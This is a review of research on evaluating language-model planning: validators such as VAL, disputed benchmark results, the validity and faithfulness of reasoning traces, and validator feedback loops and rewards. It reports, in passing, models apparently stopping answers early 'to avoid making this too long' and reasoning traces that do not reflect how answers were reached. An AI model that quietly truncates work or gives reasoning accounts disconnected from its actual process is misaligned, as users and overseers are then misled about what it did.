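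On the harder Blocksworld set with an English example, every model had a success rate of 0.00. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT 6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro also had identical averages on several other measures, including 12.85 edits per plan. Three models from different companies are unlikely to make exactly the same mistakes. The same models solved 90% to 100% of this set when the English prompt asked them to track the state, so neither the difficulty of the problems nor the use of English explains the zero scores.

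The most likely explanation is a fault in the prompts or in the program that read the answers. For example, if the prompts contained different problems from the ones VAL used, good models would all write nearly the same plan and VAL would reject it immediately. A comparison with older models also supports this explanation. OpenAI's o4-mini, from 2025, had a combined success rate of 0.91 on three-block Blocksworld and Logistics, while GPT 6 Sol, a much newer model, scored 1.00 on three-block Blocksworld but only 0.25 on Logistics.

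If the five combinations supplied a quarter of the plans, they could account for up to 25 of the 38.9 percentage points. The remaining 14 points would still be about 18% of the other plans, well above 7%. Weak models that failed almost everything probably explain part of the difference.

### Why two studies that used VAL disagree

Corrêa and colleagues write that the question of whether language models can plan "is settling", while Armony and colleagues write that the models are "still far from the reliability of symbolic planners". Both studies used VAL, with the same definition of validity, and both included Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model's success rates in Armony and colleagues' study show how much of the disagreement comes from the prompts.

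| Problem set | PDDL with an example | English with an example | English without an example | English with state tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, three blocks | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Blocksworld, more blocks | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Elevator | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Logistics | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Satellite | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

Corrêa and colleagues used only PDDL prompts. With PDDL prompts, Gemini also solved nearly every problem in four of Armony and colleagues' five sets, so the two studies agree on this point. GPT 6 Sol scored between 0.96 and 1.00 with PDDL in Elevator, Satellite and both Blocksworld sets. Claude Opus 4.8 was less reliable, scoring 0.50 in Logistics and 0.65 in Elevator.

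The exception is the easiest set, where Gemini scored only 0.28. When it was given the English version with an example, 34% of its plans were valid. Every action in its plans was applicable and matched the reference plan's action in the same position, yet the plans needed 2.72 edits on average. The invalid plans must therefore have followed the reference plan but stopped too soon. Something probably cut the answers short, such as a length limit or the program that extracted the plans. VAL correctly rejected them, but they are poor evidence that Gemini 3.1 Pro can't plan how to move three blocks.

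Some English prompts may also have lacked information. GPT 6 Sol solved every Elevator problem when the prompt included an English example and none when it didn't. Its plans were fully executable in both cases, so the ones written without an example failed only because they didn't reach the goal. The example may have clarified something about the goal that the description did not.

The mix of models also matters. Armony and colleagues' overall averages weight four small models, with success rates between 0.05 and 0.11, equally with the large ones, which scored between 0.41 and 0.54. Corrêa and colleagues tested no small models of that kind. The small models were also limited to 4,096 reasoning tokens and 1,024 output tokens when the prompt asked for state tracking, far fewer than the 65,536 that Gemini sometimes used in Corrêa and colleagues' study.

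Treating missing answers the same way in both studies would widen the disagreement between them. Corrêa and colleagues count a problem as solved only if the output contains a valid plan, and they repeated a run only after a network fault or a rate limit. Under that rule, Armony and colleagues' figures would have been even lower. Problem difficulty can't explain the disagreement either, since the more favourable study used much harder problems.

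For current large models that receive a complete PDDL description, the higher success rates are therefore the better guide. The lower rates are a reason for caution about English prompts, though it is unclear how much of the drop comes from the models and how much from the prompts. Neither study includes models released after September 2026.

### Impossible actions that end an attempt

A strict rule can also change results for agents that act one step at a time. In the study by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, the best combination of model and prompting method solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote the whole plan in advance. Every model did worse when it acted through tools, and none solved more than 40% that way.

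In theory, acting should be no harder, because an agent can read the task, write a complete plan as before, and then carry it out one action at a time. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that this strategy does at least as well as planning in advance if the agent has enough tool calls. They allowed 20 calls, or three times the length of the shortest plan if that was more. The shortfall must therefore come from how the agents behaved. The agents changed the state far more often than they inspected it, and most failed attempts ended with an inapplicable action.

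Those attempts ended there because the rules stopped an agent at its first inapplicable action, on the reasoning that such an action might be unsafe, illegal or physically impossible in real use. A misspelled action only produced an error message. The 40% figure therefore measures how often agents succeed without a single inapplicable action. It would probably have been higher if the agents could have tried again.

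### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

A 2025 dispute depended on many of the same details. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on larger and larger versions of four puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver must move a stack of *N* disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2ᴺ − 1 moves. A simulator checked each move and then the final position, and accepted solutions longer than the shortest, so its standard was plan validity.

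Every model's accuracy dropped to nearly zero beyond a certain puzzle size. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning switched on, almost always solved five disks, which take 31 moves, but began to fail at eight, which take 255. Near the point of collapse, models also wrote shorter reasoning traces, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lack problem-solving skills that generalise.

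In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Anthropic's model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiment. At about ten tokens per move, a solution for *N* disks needs roughly 10 × (2ᴺ − 1) tokens. That is about 40,950 tokens for 12 disks and 81,910 for 13, but the limit was 64,000. No model could have written out a full solution for 13 or more disks, however well it understood the puzzle.

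That objection is correct for the largest puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those with more than 12 disks from a revised version. It doesn't explain failures at eight disks, where the solution needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen suggests that models chose to stop early, and quotes one that wrote it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

Checking each move can show whether an answer failed because it stopped early or because it contained a real mistake. In the first case every move is legal but the disks haven't reached their goal, and in the second at least one move is illegal. In the revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues report that the first failure with eight disks came at around move 40 of 255, and with about ten disks typically within the first 100 of about 1,000 moves. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, a later study of the same puzzles, also describes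 the failures beyond about eight disks as broken rules, repeated states and invalid sequences. These findings are good evidence against the idea that the answers failed because of their length, as long as the simulator did not also record the end of an unfinished answer as a failed move.

A small, constant error rate could still explain much of the drop. With 99.7% accuracy per move, a model would solve the five-disk puzzle 91% of the time, the eight-disk puzzle 46% of the time and the ten-disk puzzle only 5% of the time. But a constant error rate can't explain the whole drop, because Claude made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks and after more than 100 moves with ten.

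Lawsen's other main objection, the more damaging one, was that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. In these puzzles, *N* actors and their *N* agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but Shojaee and colleagues included such puzzles and counted every answer as a failure. A planner or an exhaustive search would have revealed the mistake before any model was tested.

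Lawsen adds that models scored zero for correctly recognising that these puzzles were impossible, but offers no evidence that they did. It seems unlikely that most of them did, since o1-preview identified only 27% of unsolvable Blocksworld problems.

The revised version includes only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. Shojaee and colleagues reply that their conclusion stands because most models already failed with three pairs, which can cross in 11 trips. Claude's solutions to the three-pair puzzle were valid only up to about the fourth trip. Including unsolvable puzzles therefore made the failure look more complete than it was, but most models also failed on a solvable one.

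Lawsen also asked models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of a list of its 32,767 moves. Several models did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for firm conclusions. The output of such a program can pass the same simulator, so someone who only needs a valid plan should accept it. But writing the program is a different test from listing the moves, because the standard program for the Tower of Hanoi is famous and only a few lines long, and the computer that runs it keeps track of the disks.

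Shojaee and colleagues wanted to test that tracking. They put the algorithm into the prompt and found that models still failed at about the same puzzle size. When critics suggested that models already knew this algorithm and so gained nothing from being given it, the researchers repeated the test with a less familiar puzzle about swapping checkers and got a similar result. The two sides' experiments are therefore compatible. The models of early 2025 could state a correct procedure but could not reliably carry it out by hand over hundreds of moves.

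Two smaller details could have affected the scores. The prompt for the block-stacking puzzle asked for the fewest moves, but the simulator accepted any valid solution. Lawsen points out that a model that followed the prompt would have worked on a much harder problem than the one it was graded on. The researchers also analysed only answers in the requested format, 25 for each model and puzzle size, so their accuracy figures exclude malformed answers.

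In one case from *BeyondBench* (2025), a grader who read only the last line of the answer would have marked an invalid solution correct. The small model Qwen3-4B had to solve the Tower of Hanoi with seven disks, which takes at least 127 moves. Its first 22 moves were correct, but move 23 put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3. The answer continued for about 40 more lines and ended at number 63 with the claim that all the disks had reached the third peg.

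## Whether the reasoning behind a plan must be valid too

All the tests so far count only the actions in the model's final answer as steps. Reasoning models write a trace before that answer, and VAL never receives it. The trace consists of statements, such as that a block is clear or that one action must come before another, and any of them can be false. Requiring every step to be right can therefore mean checking the actions in the plan or the statements in the trace.

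A trace is valid if its statements are correct for the problem and it leads to a plan. The following invented examples show the four possible combinations for the *PlanBench* problem, in which the orange block has to end up on the red block.

| | Valid plan | Invalid plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid trace** | The trace notes that yellow is on orange, and that the hand must put yellow down before it can pick up orange. The answer is plan B. | The trace works out all four steps of plan B, but the answer leaves out the second. The answer is plan C. |
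| **Invalid trace** | The trace includes a false rule that a block can go only on a block that is on the table, so red has to move first. The answer is plan A. | The trace lists the hand as empty after it has unstacked yellow. The answer is plan C. |

VAL accepts plans A and B and rejects plan C, regardless of the trace. The dispute is mainly about cases like plan A, where a false rule leads to a valid plan.

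### How to check a trace

Most traces are hard to check because they are long and in loose English. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) includes part of a trace that DeepSeek R1 wrote for an obfuscated Blocksworld problem. The trace arrives at plan B with the actions renamed (feast d from c, succumb d, attack c, overcome c from a), after many false starts that begin with "wait" or "alternatively". A program could check a statement such as "Harmony is removed", but it is unclear whether a guess that the model later drops should count as an error.

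Kambhampati and colleagues add that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't show their models' raw traces. If so, Corrêa and colleagues were probably reading summaries of Gemini's traces when they saw it identify Sokoban.

Checking is much easier when the trace is supposed to follow a known procedure. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) used A\*, a standard method for finding a shortest path. A\* keeps an open list of cells it has found but not yet explored, and a closed list of cells it has explored. For each cell, it adds the number of steps from the start to an estimate of the steps remaining, which in a grid is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal. It repeatedly closes the open cell with the lowest total and adds that cell's free neighbours to the open list. Once it closes the goal, it can read off the path.

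Suppose the start is cell (1, 1) in a narrow corridor and the goal is two cells up. In the notation of *Beyond Semantics*, the trace is:

```
create 1 1 c0 c2
close  1 1 c0 c2
create 1 2 c1 c1
close  1 2 c1 c1
create 1 3 c2 c0
close  1 3 c2 c0
```

Each line gives an operation, a cell, the number of steps so far and the estimated number left. The checker carries out the operations in order on its own copies of the two lists and stops at the first one that breaks a rule. If the third line were missing, the fourth would close a cell that isn't on the open list, so the trace would be invalid even though the answer "up, up" would still be a valid plan.

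Other errors include unreadable lines, moving into walls and never closing the goal. A trace is also invalid if it leads to a different plan from the one in the answer, so the table's example of a valid trace followed by plan C would count as invalid under this definition. None of the listed errors covers closing a cell when another has a lower total, so the check seems somewhat less strict than A\* itself.

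### Finding the first error in a structured trace

Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, got checkable traces from existing models by changing the prompt. The prompt outlines a program with functions that list the applicable actions, apply one and test for the goal. It describes each function but leaves out the code, and the model has to write what the program would print. A simulator then starts from the initial state and runs the actions chosen in the trace to find the first inapplicable one. Kumar and Cohen ignore everything after that action because the state is then undefined.

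For each such error, they added a line to the prompt listing the actions that were applicable in that state. In the four grid domains, they also corrected the first action that was possible but inefficient. After 60 training problems they froze the prompt, and the model solved 100 new problems per domain without help from the simulator. The table shows DeepSeek V3's executability rate, followed by its success rate.

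| Domain | Plain request | Structured trace | Structured trace with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms, 8 × 8 grid | 16%, 0% | 40%, 33% | 89%, 89% |
| Maze, 10 × 10 grid | 3%, 0% | 20%, 16% | 40%, 21% |
| Sokoban layout without boxes | 15%, 0% | 21%, 17% | 63%, 49% |
| Sokoban with one box | 1%, 0% | 19%, 13% | 46%, 20% |
| Blocksworld, five blocks | 10%, 10% | 50%, 48% | 68%, 66% |

The corrections made plans more executable in every domain. They helped less with reaching the goal in Sokoban with a box, where a legal push can leave the box stuck in a corner.

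Kumar and Cohen tested whether the first error is the right one to correct by comparing it with alternatives on the 10 × 10 maze, using Claude Haiku 4.5. The success rate was 57% with corrections of first errors, 56% with corrections of all errors, 46% with corrections of last errors, and 51% with correct examples from random states. With 100 problems per condition, these differences could be due to chance. When the prompt had no drawing of the maze, correcting first errors was clearly better than giving random examples, with success rates of 30% and 8%.

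The simulator checks only the actions the model chose. A trace could list "move east" as possible when there is a wall to the east, and still pass if the model then chose north. The study therefore finds faults in the plan within the trace but can miss other false statements.

### Models trained on correct and irrelevant traces

*Beyond Semantics* tested plans and traces separately. Valmeekam and colleagues trained small models, with about 380 million parameters, from scratch on 500,000 mazes of 30 × 30 cells. Some models learned from mazes without loops, generated with Wilson's algorithm, and others from grids with randomly placed walls. Each training example contained a maze, an A\* trace and the correct path. In a "swapped" version of the data, each maze kept its own path but had the trace from a different maze. The table shows the results on 1,000 new mazes of the same kind as in training.

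| Training data | Valid plans | Valid traces among the valid plans |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson mazes, paths only | 10.0% | No traces |
| Wilson mazes, correct traces | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Wilson mazes, swapped traces | 83.3% | 0% |
| Random walls, correct traces | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 89.1% | 0% |

A model trained only on correct traces could still reach a valid plan through an invalid trace. This became more common on harder problems. In a separate experiment with 50,000 Wilson mazes, 12% of valid plans had invalid traces when the search was as long as in training. When the search was up to 1,000 tokens longer, that share rose to 48%, and the success rate fell from 67.8% to 16.2%.

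Valmeekam and colleagues describe a "pronounced lack of correlation" between correct plans and valid traces, but their own counts suggest otherwise for models that learned from correct traces. Across all five kinds of maze tested, the Wilson model's traces passed the check for 42.6% of problems. Together with the model's success rates, this implies that about 98% of the plans with valid traces were valid, compared with about 3% of those with invalid traces. The 98% is high partly by definition, because the check requires the trace and the answer to agree. The 3% is low partly because the model solved almost nothing in two of the five kinds of maze, but on Wilson mazes alone it would still be only about 8%, so an invalid trace was a strong sign that the plan was wrong.

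The link between valid traces and valid plans can weaken with further training. Valmeekam and colleagues continued training the models with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct plans. One model had been trained on mazes with random walls, using correct traces. On mazes of that kind, its success rate rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its valid plans with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The Wilson model kept both figures high. Developers of large reasoning models commonly use rewards of this kind, so the weakening could matter for those models too.

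The swapped traces are harder to explain, because a trace about the wrong maze contains no information about the right one, yet the models that wrote such traces did far better than the one that wrote none. Mixing correct and swapped traces in training gave worse results than using either alone, so Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that a consistent pattern matters more than meaning. *State over Tokens* (2025) proposes a different view of traces in general, in which the tokens may store intermediate results that the model needs for its next step, even if reading them as English is misleading.

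The benefit of swapped traces did not carry over to Qwen3-8B, a larger model already trained on ordinary text. It was fine-tuned on Wilson mazes and tested on mazes made by depth-first search, which have many long corridors. It solved 78.2% after training on paths only, 99.3% after training on correct traces and 76.6% after training on swapped ones. Training on paths alone did just as well as training on swapped traces, so the swapped traces apparently contributed nothing. Valmeekam and colleagues call these results largely consistent with their main experiment because swapped traces still beat the model before fine-tuning, which solved 1.3%.

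### A later test with arithmetic

A follow-up involving two of the same researchers, *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), limits the claim further. It uses iGSM, a collection of computer-generated word problems in which every quantity depends on known others. Its checker tests whether each step uses only quantities that the trace has already defined, whether they are the right ones, and whether the arithmetic is correct. In one example, the number of organs in each manatee is the sum of two other quantities. If a trace replaces one of them with an unrelated quantity that happens to have the same value, the total is right but the step fails the check.

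They trained models with 124 million parameters on problems of up to 15 operations, then tested them on longer ones as well.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% |
| None, answer only | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% |

Always answering zero would score about 15%, so swapped traces were nearly useless on long problems and slightly worse than no trace. Scrambling the words in the first tenth of the sentences did not lower the score, although the checker then rejected every trace. A scrambled passage still contains the right names and numbers, which fits the idea that a trace can store useful results without being a readable argument.

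Models trained only on correct traces again produced right answers with invalid traces. These made up 0.5% of correct answers at 15 operations, 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. At 23 operations, nearly half of the invalid traces were unreadable to the checker or otherwise malformed. Only about 16% of the correct answers had a trace that looked sound by itself but didn't fit the problem.

Both studies used small models with artificial traces. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that every researcher interviewed, including critics of AI reasoning, accepted that such negative findings may not apply to the newest commercial models.

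### Luck, recall and new problems

The reasoning trace does not affect whether a plan is correct. The argument for step-by-step validity depends on the initial state, the actions and the goal, not on where the plan came from. A plan copied from a book will deliver the package to London just as well as one worked out from scratch. Researchers treat planners the same way, and don't penalize A\* for exploring many cells that are not on the final path.

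Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that trust in a solution should come from checking the solution itself. They cite an experiment in which people saw a model's answers but couldn't verify them. Showing people the model's reasoning trace or a summary of it made them trust the answers more, whether right or wrong.

Success on one problem can be a poor guide to how a model will do on others if the reasoning behind its plan is false. Suppose the goal were for orange to be on red and red on blue. Plan B would solve this problem too, but a model that applied the false rule behind plan A would put red on the table and could never build the tower. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that to trust these systems, "you want the right answer for the right reason."

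Luck is unlikely to explain success, even on this small problem. Four blocks allow 32 actions, so choosing four at random would produce plan B about once in a million attempts. Choosing only among the applicable actions at each step would produce it once in 54. A 200-step plan is far too long to produce by luck. Recall of a similar problem, or of a recipe that works only in one domain, is a more plausible explanation.

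A trace can reveal either only if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Researchers call this faithfulness, which is separate from validity. A model might write down a false rule and then ignore it, or write a valid argument that had no influence on the plan. Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 study of open reasoning models in which 30% to 60% of trace steps had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions.

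The experiments with swapped traces also show that valid traces on familiar problems don't reliably predict success on new ones. On cave-like mazes unlike those in training, the random-wall model with swapped traces solved 95.4%, while the one with correct traces solved 62.1%. On longer arithmetic problems, the model with correct traces did far better. A suspicious trace is therefore a good reason to test a model on new problems, but only the test can show whether the model solves them. Corrêa and colleagues ran such a test by comparing the domains that Gemini recognised with those it didn't.

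### Plans and mathematical proofs

In mathematics, a right final answer can rest on false reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) gives an example where the task is to find a probability *m*/*n* and report *m* + *n*. The correct probability is 7/22, but a solution that arrives at 9/20 also gives 29, so a grader who sees only the sum can't tell the two solutions apart. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) found that models often reach correct answers to olympiad problems through flawed reasoning.

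A plan is more like the proof than the number, because it contains the steps the grader has to judge. Under the instructions for *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for checking mathematical arguments, a step is incorrect if it relies on an earlier incorrect one, even if its own calculation is right. In plan C, stacking orange on red fails for much the same reason. But a proof can often be repaired by replacing the faulty step with another argument for the same result, which leaves the later steps intact. Plan C can't be repaired this way because its faulty step has no result to preserve.

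Proofs written for a proof checker such as Lean are even more like plans. The checker checks only the finished proof, just as VAL checks only the finished plan, no matter how much confused text came before it.

However, a model can guess some planning answers correctly, just as it can guess the number 29. The answer "no plan exists" contains nothing for VAL to check, and neither does the claim that plan B is optimal. That claim needs its own proof, such as the earlier one based on an invariant, and every step of the proof has to be valid.

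## Using validators to correct and train models

A validator can help produce a valid plan as well as judge one. Suppose a model answers the *PlanBench* problem with plan C (unstack yellow from orange, pick up orange, stack orange on red). VAL reports that step 2 is inapplicable because the hand is not empty. A program puts this report into a new prompt that asks the model to try again. This repeats until VAL accepts a plan, such as plan B, or the model has used up its attempts.

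Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) generalized this loop in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. They argued that language models can't reliably plan or check plans by themselves but are good at suggesting candidates, so the model should propose plans and other programs should check them. They cite FunSearch and AlphaGeometry, two systems for mathematics, as earlier examples of this division of work. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results against the competition planners have made the claim that models can't plan outdated. But Gemini still failed on 115 of those 360 problems, so a validator is still useful.

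Kambhampati and colleagues call the judging programs critics. A hard critic tests correctness, as VAL does for PDDL plans. A soft critic judges matters such as style or the user's preferences, and may itself be a language model. The loop returns a plan only when every hard critic accepts it, so every plan it returns is correct if those critics are sound and cover all the requirements. Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, tested the approach on four scheduling domains and present this guarantee as its main advantage over better prompts. However, the loop will return nothing if the model never proposes a valid plan.

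Kambhampati and colleagues have people help write the domain description and clarify what a user wants, but keep them out of the loop between the model and the validator. Someone who keeps prompting a model until its plan looks right may be supplying the solution without noticing.

Kambhampati and colleagues accept that an existing planner can be orders of magnitude more efficient on problems it can handle, but they argue that critics are easier to combine than planners and that the loop can take on requirements that a planner's input language can't express. They tested the loop on TravelPlanner, using the benchmark's constraints as critics. With up to ten rounds, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored only about 4%, though this was about six times the previous best of 0.7%.

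### What the success rate of a loop measures

A plan that VAL accepts is valid however many failures came before it. But the success depends on both the model and the validator, and even a very poor generator can succeed with enough attempts. A program that picks four applicable actions at random has a 1 in 54 chance of producing plan B. If VAL checks each result, 161 attempts give the program a 95% chance of solving the problem. A loop's success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts.

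If one attempt succeeds with probability *q*, then *k* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *q*)ᵏ, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ.

A 95% chance of success takes 59 attempts when *q* = 0.05 and about three million when *q* is one in a million. This is why Katz and colleagues warn that retrying becomes impractical when valid plans are extremely rare among the candidates.

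The formula overestimates success when applied to an average success rate. In single attempts, GPT-4 solved 34.3% of ordinary Blocksworld problems and 4.3% of obfuscated ones. If every problem had the average chance, 15 attempts would solve 99.8% of the ordinary problems and 48% of the obfuscated ones. Kambhampati and colleagues report that GPT-4 with VAL's feedback solved 82% and about 10% within 15 rounds.

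Differences between problems probably explain much of this gap. Suppose a model has a 10% chance on half of the problems and no chance on the rest. Its average is 5%, but 59 attempts will solve just under 50% of the problems, not 95%. The correct calculation applies the formula to each problem separately and then takes the average, which researchers call pass@*k*. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) estimates it from *n* recorded attempts at a problem, of which *c* succeeded. The estimate is the chance that *k* attempts drawn from the *n* include at least one success:

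1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. If two of ten recorded attempts succeeded, the estimate for five attempts is 1 − 56/252, or 78%.

These figures hold only if the checker never accepts an invalid plan. Stechly and colleagues found that GPT-4, when checking plans in ordinary Blocksworld, accepted 18.6% of invalid plans and 84.5% of valid ones. If GPT-4 replaced VAL with those error rates, and 5% of the proposed plans were valid, only about 19% of the accepted plans would be valid, and further attempts would not raise that share. The same limit applies when code is resampled until it passes a set of tests. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) describes earlier work in which such tests accepted some incorrect code, which capped the accuracy of resampling, and the best number of attempts was often small.

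### What a validator should report

The feedback in a loop can range from "try again" to a list of every fault or a suggested correction. Stechly and colleagues found that more detailed feedback often made no difference for GPT-4. Most of the improvement remained when they gave no feedback and repeated the original prompt until a sound validator accepted an answer, which is little more than repeated sampling.

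Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, got a very different result with two smaller models. They used 50 text adventure games, each with three rooms, four objects and a two-step quest. Each model wrote a plan of up to four commands and had four attempts. The table shows how many games each model won.

| Feedback after a failed plan | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
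|---|---|---|
| Plain error message | 14 | 8 |
| Position of the error and the rejected command | 18 | 9 |
| The same, plus up to 12 commands that were possible at that point | 36 | 29 |

In one game, the model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The second command failed because the chest was already open. The list of possible commands included taking the spork from the "type 4 chest", and the model used that command in its next plan and won the game.

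The plain message already included the position of the error, so the second row doesn't show that the position is useless. The important addition was the list of commands. Writing the same information as prose instead of labelled fields made almost no difference. More attempts didn't make up for the missing information. On a subset of 15 games, neither model won more games with eight attempts than with four when it received only the plain message.

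The two findings are compatible if feedback helps mainly when it contains something the model doesn't know. A *PlanBench* prompt includes all the rules and the starting position, so GPT-4 could in principle work out everything in VAL's report. In the adventure games, the list revealed which commands the game would accept. It also nearly gave away the answer, since a quest took only two steps. For plan C, a similar list would contain only three actions, so a random choice would be right a third of the time.

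*Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2026) found the same limit in files that configure cloud services. Models either fixed a file as soon as they saw the error message or failed to fix it within four attempts. A message such as "argument not expected here" shows that a name is wrong without giving the right one. For GPT-4o, feedback cut failures in two checks that run before the policy check from 46 to 15. Policy violations rose from 9 to 14, possibly only because more files reached that check.

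### Loops with current models

A loop has less room to improve a model that already does well by itself. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tested a system in which several language-model agents write and repair a PDDL description, and a planner then finds the plan. On four *PlanBench* domains, the system raised GPT-5-mini's average success rate from 76.6% to 91.6%. With GPT-5.4, it solved every problem in three domains and more than 90% in the fourth. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% with or without the system.

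Here the planner does the searching, so a high score is evidence that the models described the problem well, not that they can plan. The corrections may also contribute little. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* separates the effect of training from that of a loop with up to five rounds of corrections. A planner could solve 9.7% of the readable problem files that Llama 3.1 8B wrote before training and 80.1% of those it wrote afterwards. Adding the loop raised the second figure only to 80.7%.

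In the tool-use experiments of *Prefix Executability* (2026), a validator can reject up to five candidate plans before an agent acts, identifying the earliest failing step each time. If it rejects all five, the agent acts without an accepted plan. The scores cover only the actions the agent carries out, not the rejected plans. This is reasonable for measuring effects on the environment, but two agents with equal scores may have needed very different amounts of correction before acting.

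### Valid moves that don't reach the goal

A program can also prevent impossible steps by offering the model only applicable actions. Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, tried this with the 8-puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles and one gap fill a 3 × 3 grid. The aim is to put the tiles in order by repeatedly sliding an adjacent tile into the gap. Every solvable puzzle can be solved in 31 moves or fewer.

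GPT-5-Thinking, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B attempted 50 random puzzles without tools. When the models had to write out a whole solution, GPT-5-Thinking solved the most, 30% with its most helpful prompt. In a separate test, the models chose one move at a time. Each prompt contained the current board, a list of all valid moves and the previous move, and a program then made the chosen move. An attempt ended if the board returned to an earlier arrangement or the model reached 50 moves.

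None of the models solved any puzzles this way. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier arrangement in every attempt, Gemini in 92% and Llama in 86%. GPT-5-mini usually avoided this but ran out of moves in 68% of its attempts. Schepanowski and Ling measured progress by adding up how many rows and columns each tile was from its proper place. On average, GPT-5-mini made about 47 valid moves but reduced this total by only about six.

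Removing impossible moves therefore did not remove the difficulty, because the model still has to choose moves that lead to the goal. Like plan D, a sequence of moves can be executable and still miss the goal. For example, two tiles can move back and forth forever without breaking a rule.

The result of zero probably understates what these models could do. They saw only the previous move, so they had no record of earlier arrangements to avoid. GPT-5-Thinking did much better when it could work out a whole solution at once. The progress measure is also imperfect, because a good solution sometimes has to move tiles away from their final places first. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have solved hard Sokoban problems, which also require search.

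Schepanowski and Ling also gave models up to three more attempts after a failed solution, each starting from the last valid board. GPT-5-Thinking's success rate rose from 30% to 68% when the prompt also described the error and gave the length of the shortest solution. That length came from a solver that had already solved the puzzle, so the improvement was partly due to the solver. The solutions took an average of 24 minutes, about 75,000 tokens and 49 moves, when 21 moves would have been enough. GPT-5-mini, however, reached its best result, 18%, when it received no feedback and continued from the last valid board.

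### Validators as a source of rewards

A loop needs a validator every time someone uses the model. Developers can instead use the validator during training, hoping the model will then write valid plans by itself. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same problem, a program gives each a score called a reward, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. If VAL supplies the reward, plans A and B can both earn the full reward. Training a model to reproduce plan B, by contrast, would discourage plan A even though it is valid.

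If every answer to a problem gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from comparing them. With three answers per problem and a 5% chance that each is valid, only 14% of problems would get at least one valid plan. This makes it tempting to give invalid plans some reward too.

In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) used such a graded reward to train a small model, Qwen3 1.7B. The examples in the table come from earlier sections.

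| Answer | Reward | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid plan | 1 | Plans A and B |
| Executable plan that misses the goal | 0.1 | Plan D |
| Plan with an inapplicable action | −0.1 | Plan C |
| Answer with a syntax error or another fault | 0 | Plan B with "stack orange" as its last step |

An answer that VAL can't parse earns more than plan C. This seems unfortunate, because on a problem where the model never finds a valid plan, the reward slightly favours malformed answers over nearly correct ones.

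Belcamino and colleagues first trained the model on plans from ten domains of the 2023 planning competition, with 4,000 examples per domain for training and validation. An untrained model almost never earned a reward from VAL, so they added that reward only after one pass through this data, when about 52% of the model's plans were valid. Two of the three versions below used a compact format without time stamps or brackets.

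| Training | Valid plans, ten familiar domains | Valid plans, two unseen domains |
|---|---|---|
| Three passes on example plans, standard format | 82.9% | 0% |
| Three passes on example plans, compact format | 72.2% | 0% |
| One pass on example plans, then one with VAL's reward, compact format | 78.1% | 0% |

Within the compact format, training with VAL's reward worked better on average than two more passes on example plans, although a pass with the reward took about five times as long. Success was much higher than for the model trained only on examples in Blocksworld (92% versus 4%) but much lower in Parking (14% versus 62%). Each figure comes from a single training run, so the overall advantage of about six percentage points is uncertain.

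The zeros are much clearer because each version attempted 500 problems from the unseen domains. Most of the actions in these plans were applicable, but the plans looped or wandered without approaching the goal, much as the models did in the 8-puzzle. The graded reward can't be the cause, because the models trained only on examples did the same. Belcamino and colleagues caution that they tested one small model on two unseen domains, so the result may not apply to larger models or more varied training.

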